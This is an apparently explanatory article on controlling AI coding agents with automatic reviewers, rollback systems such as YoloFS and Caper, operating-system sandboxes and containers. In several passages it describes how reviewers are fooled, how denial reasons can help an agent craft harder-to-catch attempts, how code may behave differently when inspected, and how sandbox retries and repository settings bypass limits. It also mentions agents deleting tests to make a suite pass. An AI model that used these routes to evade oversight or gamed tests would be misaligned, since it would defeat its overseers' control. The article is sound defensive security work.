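OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* bases the decision on the level of risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical ones. An action doesn't run if Codex can't assemble the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails or times out, or if the answer is unreadable. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout is not evidence of danger. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

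*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 needed approval from an automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person.

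The reviewer's 99% approval rate would look alarming in a person, so the tests on dangerous cases matter more. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories, though the latter rate fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. They also report that red-team testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to offer guarantees. The OpenAI and Anthropic miss rates don't show which product is safer, because OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

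OpenAI advises against broad allow rules, such as one for every `python` command, and suggests narrow ones such as `cargo test`, the test command for Rust projects. But `cargo test`, like `npm test`, runs whatever code the project's tests contain. In the Codex version that Li tested, a command that matched an allow rule also ran outside the sandbox. A developer who wants fewer reviews is safer adjusting the sandbox so that the tests can run inside it.

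### What a 17% miss rate adds up to

Suppose an agent makes ten harmful attempts, and the reviewer misses each with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. The chance of catching all ten is 0.83^10, or about 16%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%.

At the ends of the confidence interval, a miss rate of 9% gives 61% and a miss rate of 30% gives 97%.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because whatever causes one can cause another. A classifier that treats "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push will probably do so again. If all ten attempts were identical and always received the same verdict, the chance of any miss would be only 17%, but a miss would let all ten through. An agent that is given the reason for each denial may also use it to choose its next attempt, so later attempts may be harder to catch. The limit on consecutive denials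 helps with this. If the attempts are independent and consecutive, the chance that one succeeds before the third denial is 1 − 0.83^3, or about 43%.

The expected number of harmful actions that get through is the number reviewed, times the share that are harmful, times the miss rate, so how often the agent attempts something harmful matters as much as how often the reviewer misses it. Suppose the reviewer checks 10,000 actions with a miss rate of 17%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, it misses 1.7 on average. If one in 100,000 is harmful, it misses 0.017 on average, or about one for every 60 sets of 10,000 actions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it blocks about 40 harmless actions in either case.

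Halving the rate of harmful attempts therefore helps as much as halving the miss rate. Anthropic's test doesn't measure how often harmful attempts occur, because Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions separately from the 10,000 ordinary calls. A team can still make such attempts rarer, for example by using a better-behaved model or keeping the agent away from untrusted text.

### Running the command and looking at the result

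A trial run shows effects of a command that can't be seen in its text. The software runs the command in an environment where it can undo the command's changes, inspects those changes, and then keeps or discards them. Database engineers call an all-or-nothing operation of this kind a transaction. Committing a transaction keeps its changes, and rolling it back restores the earlier state.

Yan (2025) built a basic version, described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*. It directly runs any command on its read-only list and blocks any command on its destructive list. Before running any other command, it copies the workspace. If the command exits with code zero, it deletes the copy. Otherwise, it restores the workspace from the copy.

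Yan tested the prototype on ten scenarios, with 20 attempts in each of four categories, and every attempt ended as intended. The agent ran on a model of about 26 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave. Copying a 250 MB workspace added about 1.8 seconds to a package installation. Yan gives this overhead as 14.5%, but the reported time rose from 4.69 seconds without the prototype to 6.51 with it, an increase of about 39%.

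The bigger weakness is that the prototype relies on the exit code to judge a run. It would accept a script that deletes the source code and then exits with code zero. A failing test returns a nonzero code, so the prototype would discard any logs and reports the test wrote, which a developer needs to fix the test.

YoloFS, a Linux file system by Zhong and colleagues, replaces the exit code with a record of changes. In the running example it would work as follows:

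1. The agent runs `npm test` with YoloFS between it and the real files. YoloFS stores every change separately.
2. If a dependency tries to read the developer's login key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the developer about that particular file.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

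The test used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job (for example, a deployment script deleted the source folder), so the agent accepted them and left them for the user to catch. On 112 routine file operations, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with about the same success rate. Codex also averaged 0.4.

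A question about a named file is much easier to answer than one about a long shell command. But YoloFS still relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes or on a person to find them at the end.

### Caper: judging effects before keeping them

Caper gives the record of changes to an independent model before anything becomes permanent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe these steps:

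1. Caper takes a snapshot of a container with no network access.
2. It runs the command there, traces its system calls and withholds its output from the agent.
3. It compares the workspace before and after, and condenses the trace into a short report. The report lists changed files, attempted connections, reads of credential files and any output that may contain secrets.
4. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
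5. If it approves, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Caper keeps the result of the run it inspected, so an approved command runs only once and nothing can change between the check and the execution.

Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks that an agent could complete in a harmful way, for example by leaking a credential. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer that sees only the command cannot tell the two apart.

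| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The most informative comparison gives Caper's reviewer different kinds of evidence. When it had the conversation but no effects, the reviewer left 17.6% of YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins. A reviewer that blocks readily can prevent a great deal of harm without a trial run, but it also stops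 much legitimate work.

The figures for the other systems have several limitations. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so they did not measure the product Anthropic ships. Their version of YoloFS showed changes to the agent but blocked nothing, and they scored the files before any user review, so the results leave out YoloFS's questions about sensitive files and its final safeguard, the user's review. Each system attempted each task once.

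Caper also interferes with ordinary work. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks, down from 57.4% without approval. The typical review took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

A single run can also mislead, because a program may behave differently depending on the time or its surroundings, or make only a small change with each command. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so Caper's low rates of harm apply to programs that behave the same whether or not they are being inspected.

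### What a rollback cannot reverse

A trial run actually executes the command, which may be hostile, so it needs a sandbox at least as much as an ordinary run does. Without limits on what the command can reach, it may do damage before anyone inspects the result. Restoring a directory reverses only changes to that directory. As Yan points out, it cannot "un-send" a request to another computer. If a trial run changes a shared database or uploads a credential, the effect remains after the directory is restored.

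An agent can reverse some outside effects with another action, such as shutting down a cloud server it started. Yan suggests that later designs issue such corrective actions automatically, but this would require a known corrective action for every operation the agent may perform. Some operations, such as sending someone a password, can't be reversed.

YoloFS asks before it lets a command read a secret. Caper's container has no network, so a program's attempt to connect appears in the report but no data leaves. This makes it hard to run tests that need a remote service. Wu and colleagues suggest recording such requests and answering them with placeholders, or allowing selected destinations such as package registries. Downloads from a registry stay in the container and disappear on rollback, but rollback can't recall anything the command sends to the registry.

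### Judging intent and widening limits

Unlike a sandbox, a reviewer can take the user's wishes into account. A person, or a model that has read the request, can tell whether the developer asked the agent to delete a test or the agent deleted it to make the suite pass. This works only if the request is genuine, so it would not have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

Approval can also loosen a sandbox's limits when a task needs more access. Suppose the repaired test downloads sample data from a site that the sandbox blocks. The sandbox can only block the connection, so someone has to judge whether the job justifies it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration for the company's own staff that turns on auto-review, requires every session to use a sandbox, and asks for approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

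Such an approval should cover as little as possible, because a permanent rule would still allow the connection after the test that needed it was gone. When a user overrules Codex's reviewer, the permission covers one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer also examines and may refuse.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. People are more likely to review them well if the sandbox handles routine commands and the few remaining prompts name the file, destination or change involved.

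## Limiting one command with operating-system permissions

Once `npm test` is running, only the operating system can block what the tests do, and it can do so in several ways. To compare them, suppose a dependency in the test suite adds a line to the developer's shell startup file and connects to an unknown server on the internet, neither of which she asked for.

### A separate user account

The simplest measure is to run the agent under its own account, without administrator rights. On Linux and macOS, each file has an owner, a group, and separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. When the dependency tries to open the developer's startup file for writing, the kernel compares the process's user ID with that of the file's owner. The two differ, and other accounts normally cannot write to a startup file, so the kernel returns "Permission denied". If the developer has also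 closed her home directory to other accounts, the process cannot read her login keys either.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Repairing a test requires access to one repository and permission to run Node.js, but not access to the developer's cloud keys or the rest of her home directory.

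A separate account leaves a good deal open:

- File permissions don't apply to internet connections, so the dependency's second action succeeds. Any account can normally connect to any server.
- The process can read every file that is open to all accounts, which on many machines means most of the disk outside the home directories.
- It can start programs such as `sudo` that run under another user's ID, and a bug in one of these could give it administrator rights.
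- All the agent's jobs share the account, so a bad command can plant something that runs during the next job.

The developer and the agent also both need to write to the repository, which usually requires a shared group and some permission changes. Only an administrator can create the account. The other mechanisms on Linux and macOS let an ordinary program give up rights for a single command, without a new account.

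### Namespaces and bubblewrap

Linux can give a group of processes its own version of a system resource, such as the table of mounted disks, the list of processes or the network interfaces. This private version is called a namespace, and containers consist largely of namespaces. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both create namespaces with bubblewrap, a tool that works without administrator rights. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap always creates a new mount namespace, which starts empty, and the caller adds the parts of the disk that the command should have access to. New user, process and network namespaces are optional.

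OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes the order in which Codex fills the mount namespace:

1. Codex mounts the whole disk read-only.
2. It mounts the workspace again at the same place, this time writable.
3. It mounts `.git` and `.codex`, inside the workspace, as read-only once more.

Each mount covers whatever was at that path before, so a different order would give different permissions.

When the dependency tries to write to the startup file, the kernel looks up the path in the process's own mount namespace, finds a read-only mount there, and returns "Read-only file system". The file's ordinary permissions would have allowed the write, because the process still has the developer's user ID.

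The connection fails because a new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs inside the sandbox. If the dependency looks up the server by name, the lookup fails. If it already has the server's numeric address, the kernel finds no route and returns "Network is unreachable". Claude Code's sandbox allows outside connections only through a local channel to an external proxy, which checks the name of each destination. Programs that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted server.

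An ordinary user needs a user namespace to create these other namespaces. Inside it, a process has administrator-like rights over its own namespaces and nothing else. However, user namespaces let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that only administrators could reach before, and attackers have found bugs there. Debian notes that stopping ordinary users from creating user namespaces makes some attacks on the kernel harder. Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04, which stops bubblewrap from working until an administrator allows it. OpenAI gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic gives a security profile that exempts only bubblewrap, which fits the principle of least privilege better.

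### Landlock, seccomp and the no-new-privileges flag

Landlock, another Linux feature, leaves the process's view of the disk unchanged and adds a check to each access. Before starting a command, the agent software gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations allowed in each. Any process can restrict itself this way, even one without special rights (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). When the dependency opens the startup file for writing, the kernel checks the ordinary permissions, which allow the write, and then the Landlock rules, which don't, so it returns "Permission denied".

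Recent kernels also accept Landlock rules for network connections, but these rules work by port number. A rule that allows connections to npm's package registry on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, also allows connections to an attacker's server on that port. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Landlock as a fallback for Linux machines where Codex can't use its preferred combination of bubblewrap and seccomp.

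A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs before each system call, with the call's number and raw arguments as input. It can't selectively block the write to the startup file, because the call that opens a file passes the file's name as an address in memory, and the filter can't read what is stored there. Refusing every such call would stop Node.js from starting. The connection is easier to block, because a program must create a socket before it can connect, and the type of socket is a plain number among the arguments. A filter can refuse internet sockets, so the attempt fails before the program has named a destination.

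Filters can also block Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Many of these appear as files, and a network namespace alone doesn't block those. Anthropic warns, for example, that access to the socket of Docker, the common container software, effectively gives a command access to the host. Claude Code's seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, but it is optional and comes with the package `@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime`. It is especially useful on WSL2, the Linux environment built into Windows, where a Linux command can start Windows programs through such a socket.

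Once a process sets the no-new-privileges flag, a program it starts, such as `sudo`, gets no more rights than the process has, because the kernel ignores the marker that would run the program under its owner's ID. Bubblewrap sets the flag because such programs are the traditional way to escape older forms of confinement. An ordinary process must also set the flag before the kernel will accept its seccomp filter or Landlock rules.

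### Why child processes keep the limits

Every program that `npm test` starts, including any browser that the test runner jest opens, begins with a fork followed by an execve. According to the Linux kernel documentation, every new thread inherits its parent's Landlock restrictions, much as it inherits seccomp filters. A forked process also keeps its parent's namespaces and no-new-privileges flag, and all of these limits remain after execve replaces the program.

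Linux has no system call for removing a Landlock restriction or a seccomp filter, or for clearing the flag. A process can add restrictions, but the kernel applies them together with the old ones, so they can't widen the process's access. If the process creates another user and mount namespace, the kernel copies the existing mounts and locks the read-only ones as read-only. The browser that jest starts therefore has no more access than the first shell had, and the developer doesn't need to know which programs her tests will start.

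A confined process can still affect things outside the sandbox by sending a request to a program that isn't confined. Docker's background service, for example, starts containers for any process that can reach its socket. A sandbox therefore has to restrict which local programs a command can contact, as well as which files it can open.

### Seatbelt on macOS

On a Mac, Codex and Claude Code both use macOS's built-in Seatbelt. Codex writes a profile that lists the permitted operations and starts the command under it with `sandbox-exec`. When the dependency tries to change the startup file, the kernel checks the profile and returns "Operation not permitted". The dependency's network connection fails with the same message or at the name lookup. Claude Code's profile permits a connection to its proxy. Child processes inherit the profile, as they inherit the limits on Linux.

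Claude Code's sandbox also blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another. Users can change a setting to allow them for tools such as `open`. Anthropic warns that code execution is then no longer isolated, because a command can launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt to the user.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows has no single built-in tool that suits a coding agent. OpenAI considered three built-in tools. AppContainer is meant for applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start almost any tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, separates the agent from the developer's files and tools, and it isn't available on Home editions. The third, a system of trust levels, would have let every low-trust process on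 the computer write to the workspace.

OpenAI instead built its own sandbox around restricted tokens. Each Windows process has a token, a record of its identity and rights, and each file has a list of the identities that may use it. If the token is write-restricted, Windows checks every write twice. First, the user running the process must have permission, and second, so must at least one identity on a list inside the token. Codex creates an artificial identity called `sandbox-write` for that list and gives it write access to the workspace and any other directories the user has added. In the first version of the sandbox, the dependency's write to the developer's startup file would pass the first check, because she is allowed to change the file, but fail the second.

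Blocking network access was harder. OpenAI wanted the first version to work without administrator rights, which ruled out firewall rules. Codex instead set environment variables that directed common network tools to a dead address. The dependency could still connect by ignoring those variables, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". Even with administrator rights, Windows Firewall couldn't match the artificial identity, and a rule against `python.exe` would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs.

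OpenAI solved this by going back to separate user accounts. Codex now creates two, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and runs its commands under one of them with a restricted token. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. Setup requires an administrator's approval, and Codex also has to give the new accounts permission to read files in the developer's home directory, because Windows denies them access by default.

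OpenAI calls this version `elevated` and keeps the older design as a fallback called `unelevated`. The fallback still relies on environment settings to keep commands offline, so anyone assessing a Windows machine should check which version it uses.

### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

Many other agents have much less protection. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents and found controls ranging from Mini-SWE-Agent's limits on cost and number of steps to Codex's sandbox on three operating systems. Users can add a sandbox to an agent that lacks one, for example by starting the agent under Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime.

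The table gives the defaults in Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 and OpenAI's of June and July 2026. Both companies change them often.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No; the user turns it on with `/sandbox` or a setting | Yes |
| Readable paths | Almost the whole disk, including credential files | Almost the whole disk |
| Writable paths | Working directory, a temporary directory, and directories the user has added | Workspace and temporary directories; for folders without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode |
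| Protected paths in the workspace | `hooks` and `config` inside `.git`; agent settings, editor settings and shell startup files | All of `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Network | No destinations allowed in advance; new ones need approval | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox; requires WSL2 | Own sandbox |

Claude Code and Codex both protect some paths inside the workspace because other programs may later run the files there or act on their contents. For example, a script in `.git/hooks` can run with the developer's full permissions the next time she commits from her own terminal. Claude Code protects only the dangerous parts of `.git`, so an agent can still make commits. Codex protects the whole directory, so a commit has to run outside the sandbox, normally with approval.

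Neither list covers everything somebody may run later. The agent needs to edit `package.json` and the test files, and the developer may run those tests in an ordinary terminal. OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive for this reason.

The file limits and network limits also depend on each other. A command without network limits can send out any file it can read, and a command without file limits can get network access by changing a program or setting that something outside the sandbox will use. A sample Codex configuration in slides from UT Austin overrides the default and turns network access on, with a note that installations fail without it.

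### The 84% fall in prompts

Claude Code can run most commands inside its sandbox without asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

This figure measures interruptions, not prevented harm. A sandbox that allowed everything could eliminate every prompt, and the post gives no count of harmful actions stopped. Fewer prompts may still help indirectly by reducing approval fatigue, as Anthropic's later test with paid testers suggests, but nobody has measured whether the sandbox itself has this effect.

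### Closing the gaps

#### Secrets that commands can read

By default, both products let the dependency read the developer's login keys. Blocking the network reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the agent software sends the tests' output to the model, and a later command may have network access.

Claude Code's `denyRead` setting stops sandboxed commands from reading a path, but it doesn't apply to the built-in Read tool. A `Read` deny rule in the permission settings is better because it restricts the built-in tool and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's configuration. A broader setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, removes commands' access to the home directory and most other places where users keep files.

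Environment variables need separate treatment because commands inherit them and Claude Code has no built-in list of the ones that hold secrets. If the developer names those variables under `sandbox.credentials`, Claude Code removes them before each sandboxed command starts.

In Codex, a permission profile can deny access to particular paths, such as `~/.ssh`, or to every file whose name ends in `.env`. A stricter profile denies access to the whole disk except the workspace and the system files that common tools need. These profiles were still in beta in July 2026, and Codex ignores them if the older sandbox settings are present. Either product may need an exception for git, which can't use login keys that the sandbox hides.

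#### Processes outside the sandbox

Claude Code's helper commands and local tool servers, like hooks, run outside its sandbox with the developer's full access. Tool servers are programs that give an agent extra abilities, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Codex's permission profiles don't apply to MCP servers either.

Permission rules can limit the built-in file and web tools, but they don't confine a hook or a server that is already running. To confine those, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. A developer can also remove any hooks and servers that the job doesn't need.

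#### Commands that leave the sandbox

Harmless test suites often fail in a sandbox. Jest may hang in Claude Code's sandbox because it uses watchman, a file-watching program that doesn't work there. Running `jest --no-watchman` fixes this. On Linux, tests can't directly reach a database that the developer started outside the sandbox, because each sandboxed command has its own private localhost. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox.

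Claude Code may respond to such a failure by proposing to retry the command outside the sandbox. If an allow rule matches the command, the retry needs no further approval from the user. For example, if a developer has a rule allowing `npm test` and the sandbox blocks part of the test run, Claude Code can rerun the tests with the developer's full access without asking her. Li found a similar link between allow rules and the sandbox in Codex.

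Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries. A developer who wants to keep them can add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which requires a prompt even when an allow rule matches.

Claude Code also has an `excludedCommands` list of commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends allowing access to the one directory or host a tool needs before resorting to this list. Exclusion is especially risky for tools that take instructions from the workspace. For example, `docker compose` reads a configuration file there, so if it is on the list, the agent can edit that file and then run `docker compose` with full access.

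#### A sandbox that never starts

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit at startup instead. With this setting, it always exits on native Windows, so an organisation with Windows machines has to exempt them or move their users to WSL2 or a container.

If bubblewrap is missing, Codex warns the user at startup and tries its own helper, which needs the same kernel support. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy.

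Claude Code's network limit can also lapse while the sandbox is running. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off permission checks, commands may connect to hosts the user never approved. The `strictAllowlist` setting keeps the limit in force, which matters to anyone who turns off prompts assuming the sandbox will replace them.

#### Settings from the repository

A repository can contain settings for the agent, written by whoever controls the project. Since Anthropic fixed the three flaws reported by January 2026, Claude Code reads these settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder. Anthropic recommends that developers of similar tools treat opening a project, loading its configuration and any program listening on a local port with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

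Once a user trusts a folder, the folder's settings can loosen Claude Code's sandbox, for example by adding entries to `excludedCommands`. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had disabled them in their own settings. Users can prevent this by updating, then disabling unsandboxed retries either in administrator-managed settings or in a file passed with `--settings` at startup. Claude Code then ignores repository settings that would weaken the sandbox.

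A file for that purpose could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The two deny rules hide the developer's login keys and Amazon cloud credentials. She would add rules for any other credentials she keeps. With these settings and no added exclusions, a test that needs Docker fails instead of running with her full permissions, so she has to run it in another isolated environment.

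## Choosing and configuring a container or virtual machine

A container can hold a single command or the whole agent session. If it holds the session, the file tools, hooks and local tool servers that Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves on the host run in the container too. According to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, the company's sandbox runtime also encloses the whole session, but on Linux it lists the files to protect only once, at launch. If the agent later creates or downloads another repository, the list doesn't cover that repository's git hooks.

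A container starts from an image, a package of files that might hold a small Linux system, Node.js and npm. A container engine, such as Docker or Podman, unpacks the image and starts processes with their own namespaces, a seccomp filter and any limits on memory and processor time. These processes can read only the image's files and any directories the developer adds from her own disk, so they can't read a credential file elsewhere on her disk, even if she has forgotten about it. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex instead make almost the whole disk readable by default, and the developer has to block the paths she wants to protect.

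A container shares the host's kernel. When a test inside the container opens a file, the host's kernel carries out the request, so a flaw in that kernel can give the test access to the host or to other containers. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel rather than macOS's.

### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces a container's contact with the host's kernel by intercepting its system calls. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. A program called Sentry acts as a kernel for the container and answers most of the calls itself, while a second program, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. A hostile test usually has to find a flaw in Sentry before it can attack the real kernel. The host still handles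 some calls, which is why the paper rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine.

Because Sentry is a reimplementation, some programs run slower on it or fail. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes an alternative, gives the example of build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. The delay hardly mattered there because the agents spent most of their time waiting half a second or more for a model to reply. A JavaScript test suite that loads thousands of small files could slow down much more.

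A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the system calls of every program inside it. A program called a hypervisor allocates the real machine's processors and memory to virtual machines. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine, and needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the virtual devices, to reach the host.

A virtual machine lets the developer give the agent more freedom inside it. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes an Ubuntu virtual machine in which agents have full administrator rights, so they can install compilers and repair system packages without asking. An agent with those rights can also switch off a firewall inside the machine, so any network limit that must hold has to be outside it. Everything in the machine is exposed if the agent goes wrong, so Nagashima advises using each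 machine for only one project.

MicroVMs are virtual machines with most of the usual hardware left out. Amazon developed Firecracker to run customers' short programs. It emulates only a few devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack. Kata Containers runs each container in its own small virtual machine and still works with ordinary container images.

Both normally need processor features that many rented servers don't offer, because those servers are already virtual machines. Moore and Zenla (2025) note in *Goldilocks Isolation* that Amazon's physical servers, which have these features, start at more than $4 an hour, while its smallest virtual server costs less than a cent an hour. These prices compare a whole server with a small part of one, but a team planning to use microVMs should still check what its cloud provider supports.

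### A container launch for the test task

Suppose the repository is on the developer's Linux machine with its dependencies installed. This script runs the tests in a Docker container:

```sh
timeout --kill-after=10s 10m \
  docker run --name npm-test \
    --user 1000:1000 \
    --cap-drop=ALL \
    --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
    --read-only \
    --tmpfs /tmp:noexec,nosuid,size=512m \
    --env HOME=/tmp \
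    --mount type=bind,source="$PWD",target=/work \
    --workdir /work \
    --network=none \
    --cpus=2 \
    --memory=4g --memory-swap=4g \
    --pids-limit=256 \
    node:24 npm test
status=$?
docker rm --force npm-test
exit "$status"
```

#### Identity and privileges

The option `--user 1000:1000` runs the tests under an ordinary user and group ID. In a standard Docker installation, root inside the container has the same ID as root on the host, so a process that escaped as root could control the whole machine. A developer whose own ID isn't 1000 has to substitute her own numbers, or the tests can't write to her files. Podman and Docker can also run "rootless", which means the engine itself has no administrator rights. Rootless modes translate user IDs between container and host, so the right numbers may be different there. Another reason to avoid root is that Claude Code refuses to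 start as root on Linux and macOS with permission prompts switched off.

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as changing a file's owner or configuring the network. Docker gives root in a container a reduced set by default, and `--cap-drop=ALL` removes the rest. A process that becomes root inside the container then gains little. Installing system packages or changing file ownership will fail, so the developer should do both when building the image.

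The `no-new-privileges` option sets the kernel's `no_new_privs` flag, so `sudo` can't grant extra rights and any test script that depends on `sudo` will break.

#### Files

`--read-only` protects the files that came with the image from changes. Without it, a process with sufficient rights could replace the `npm` program with an altered copy, which later commands would then run. This protection matters less here, because the script deletes the container after one test run, than in a container that an agent uses all day. Programs that write logs or caches to their usual places will fail, so the script provides a temporary directory in memory and sets it as npm's home directory. The `noexec` setting prevents programs from running directly out of that directory, so a test that compiles a helper program there and tries to run it will fail.

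The `--mount` line gives the container access to the repository and nothing else on the developer's disk. When the dependency from the previous section tries to add a line to her shell startup file, it can write only to a temporary file that disappears with the container. It can't read her login keys because they aren't in the container. Tests that use a shared configuration file or a neighbouring project will fail until she mounts that file or directory too, preferably read-only.

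The repository stays writable, including `package.json` and the git hooks, which Claude Code and Codex protect in their own sandboxes. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which the container mounts the host's repository read-only and the agent works on a clone inside the container. The agent then can't change the original, but somebody has to bring the finished work out of the container.

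Mounting the working directory can also make writes faster. On a cloud server with a solid-state disk, Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, measured a median write speed of 1.1 MB per second in the container's own file layer and 194 MB per second in a mounted volume. Individual runs varied enormously and the gap didn't appear on a Mac, so other machines may not show the same ratio, but a slow build is worth measuring.

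#### Network and the engine's control socket

`--network=none` stops a dependency from connecting to an unknown server, but it also blocks `npm install` and any test that needs a remote service. Allowing only selected destinations requires separate network rules.

A container can't reach the engine's control socket unless somebody mounts it, so the script needs no option to block it. Leaving the socket unmounted matters as much as any of the options, since access to it amounts to access to the host. Tests that start their own database containers will fail without the socket. The developer can start the database herself on a private container network, or move the job to a virtual machine with its own engine. Docker Sandboxes, which is free, provides a microVM of this kind.

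#### Resource limits

The `--cpus=2` limit prevents a busy test from taking processor time that other programs on the machine need. It also slows parallel tests, and some may then exceed their time limits. Khan found that such limits are approximate. Containers limited to half a processor used an average of 60.5% of a processor on the cloud server and 71.6% under Docker Desktop on a Mac, where some readings reached 247%.

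If the tests need more than 4 GiB of memory, the kernel kills a process in the container instead of letting the whole machine run short. Without the second memory option, Docker also lets the container use an equal amount of swap space on disk. An out-of-memory failure can look like a bug, and an agent that doesn't know about the limit may start changing correct code. For comparison, *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB per idle agent container and 200 MB at peak, but a project that tests in a real browser can need far more.

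A limit of 256 processes stops a test that keeps creating new ones. Linux counts threads towards the limit, and a Node.js process has around ten, so the limit allows roughly two dozen Node.js processes. A test runner that starts one worker per processor can exceed that on a large server, so the developer should set the number of workers herself.

The ten-minute limit ends a run that hangs. The timer runs outside the container, where the tests can't interfere with it, and `docker rm` removes anything still running afterwards. Slow but working test suites will need a longer limit. The agent software should report a timeout separately from a test failure, or the agent may try to fix a test that was only slow.

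None of these options limits disk space. A test can fill the developer's disk by writing to the repository, unless she puts the working copy on a fixed-size volume. Nagashima warns that virtual machines can also use up the host's storage if their virtual disks grow as needed.

To run the whole agent session in the container, she replaces `npm test` with the command that starts the agent. The image must then include the agent software. The agent also needs a connection to its model, a login, a place to store its settings and more than ten minutes to run.

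### Launches that undo the protection

When a tool in the container can't find a file, mounting only that file, read-only, usually fixes the problem. Mounting the whole home directory is quickest, but it also exposes the login keys, cloud credentials and startup files that were supposed to stay outside the container.

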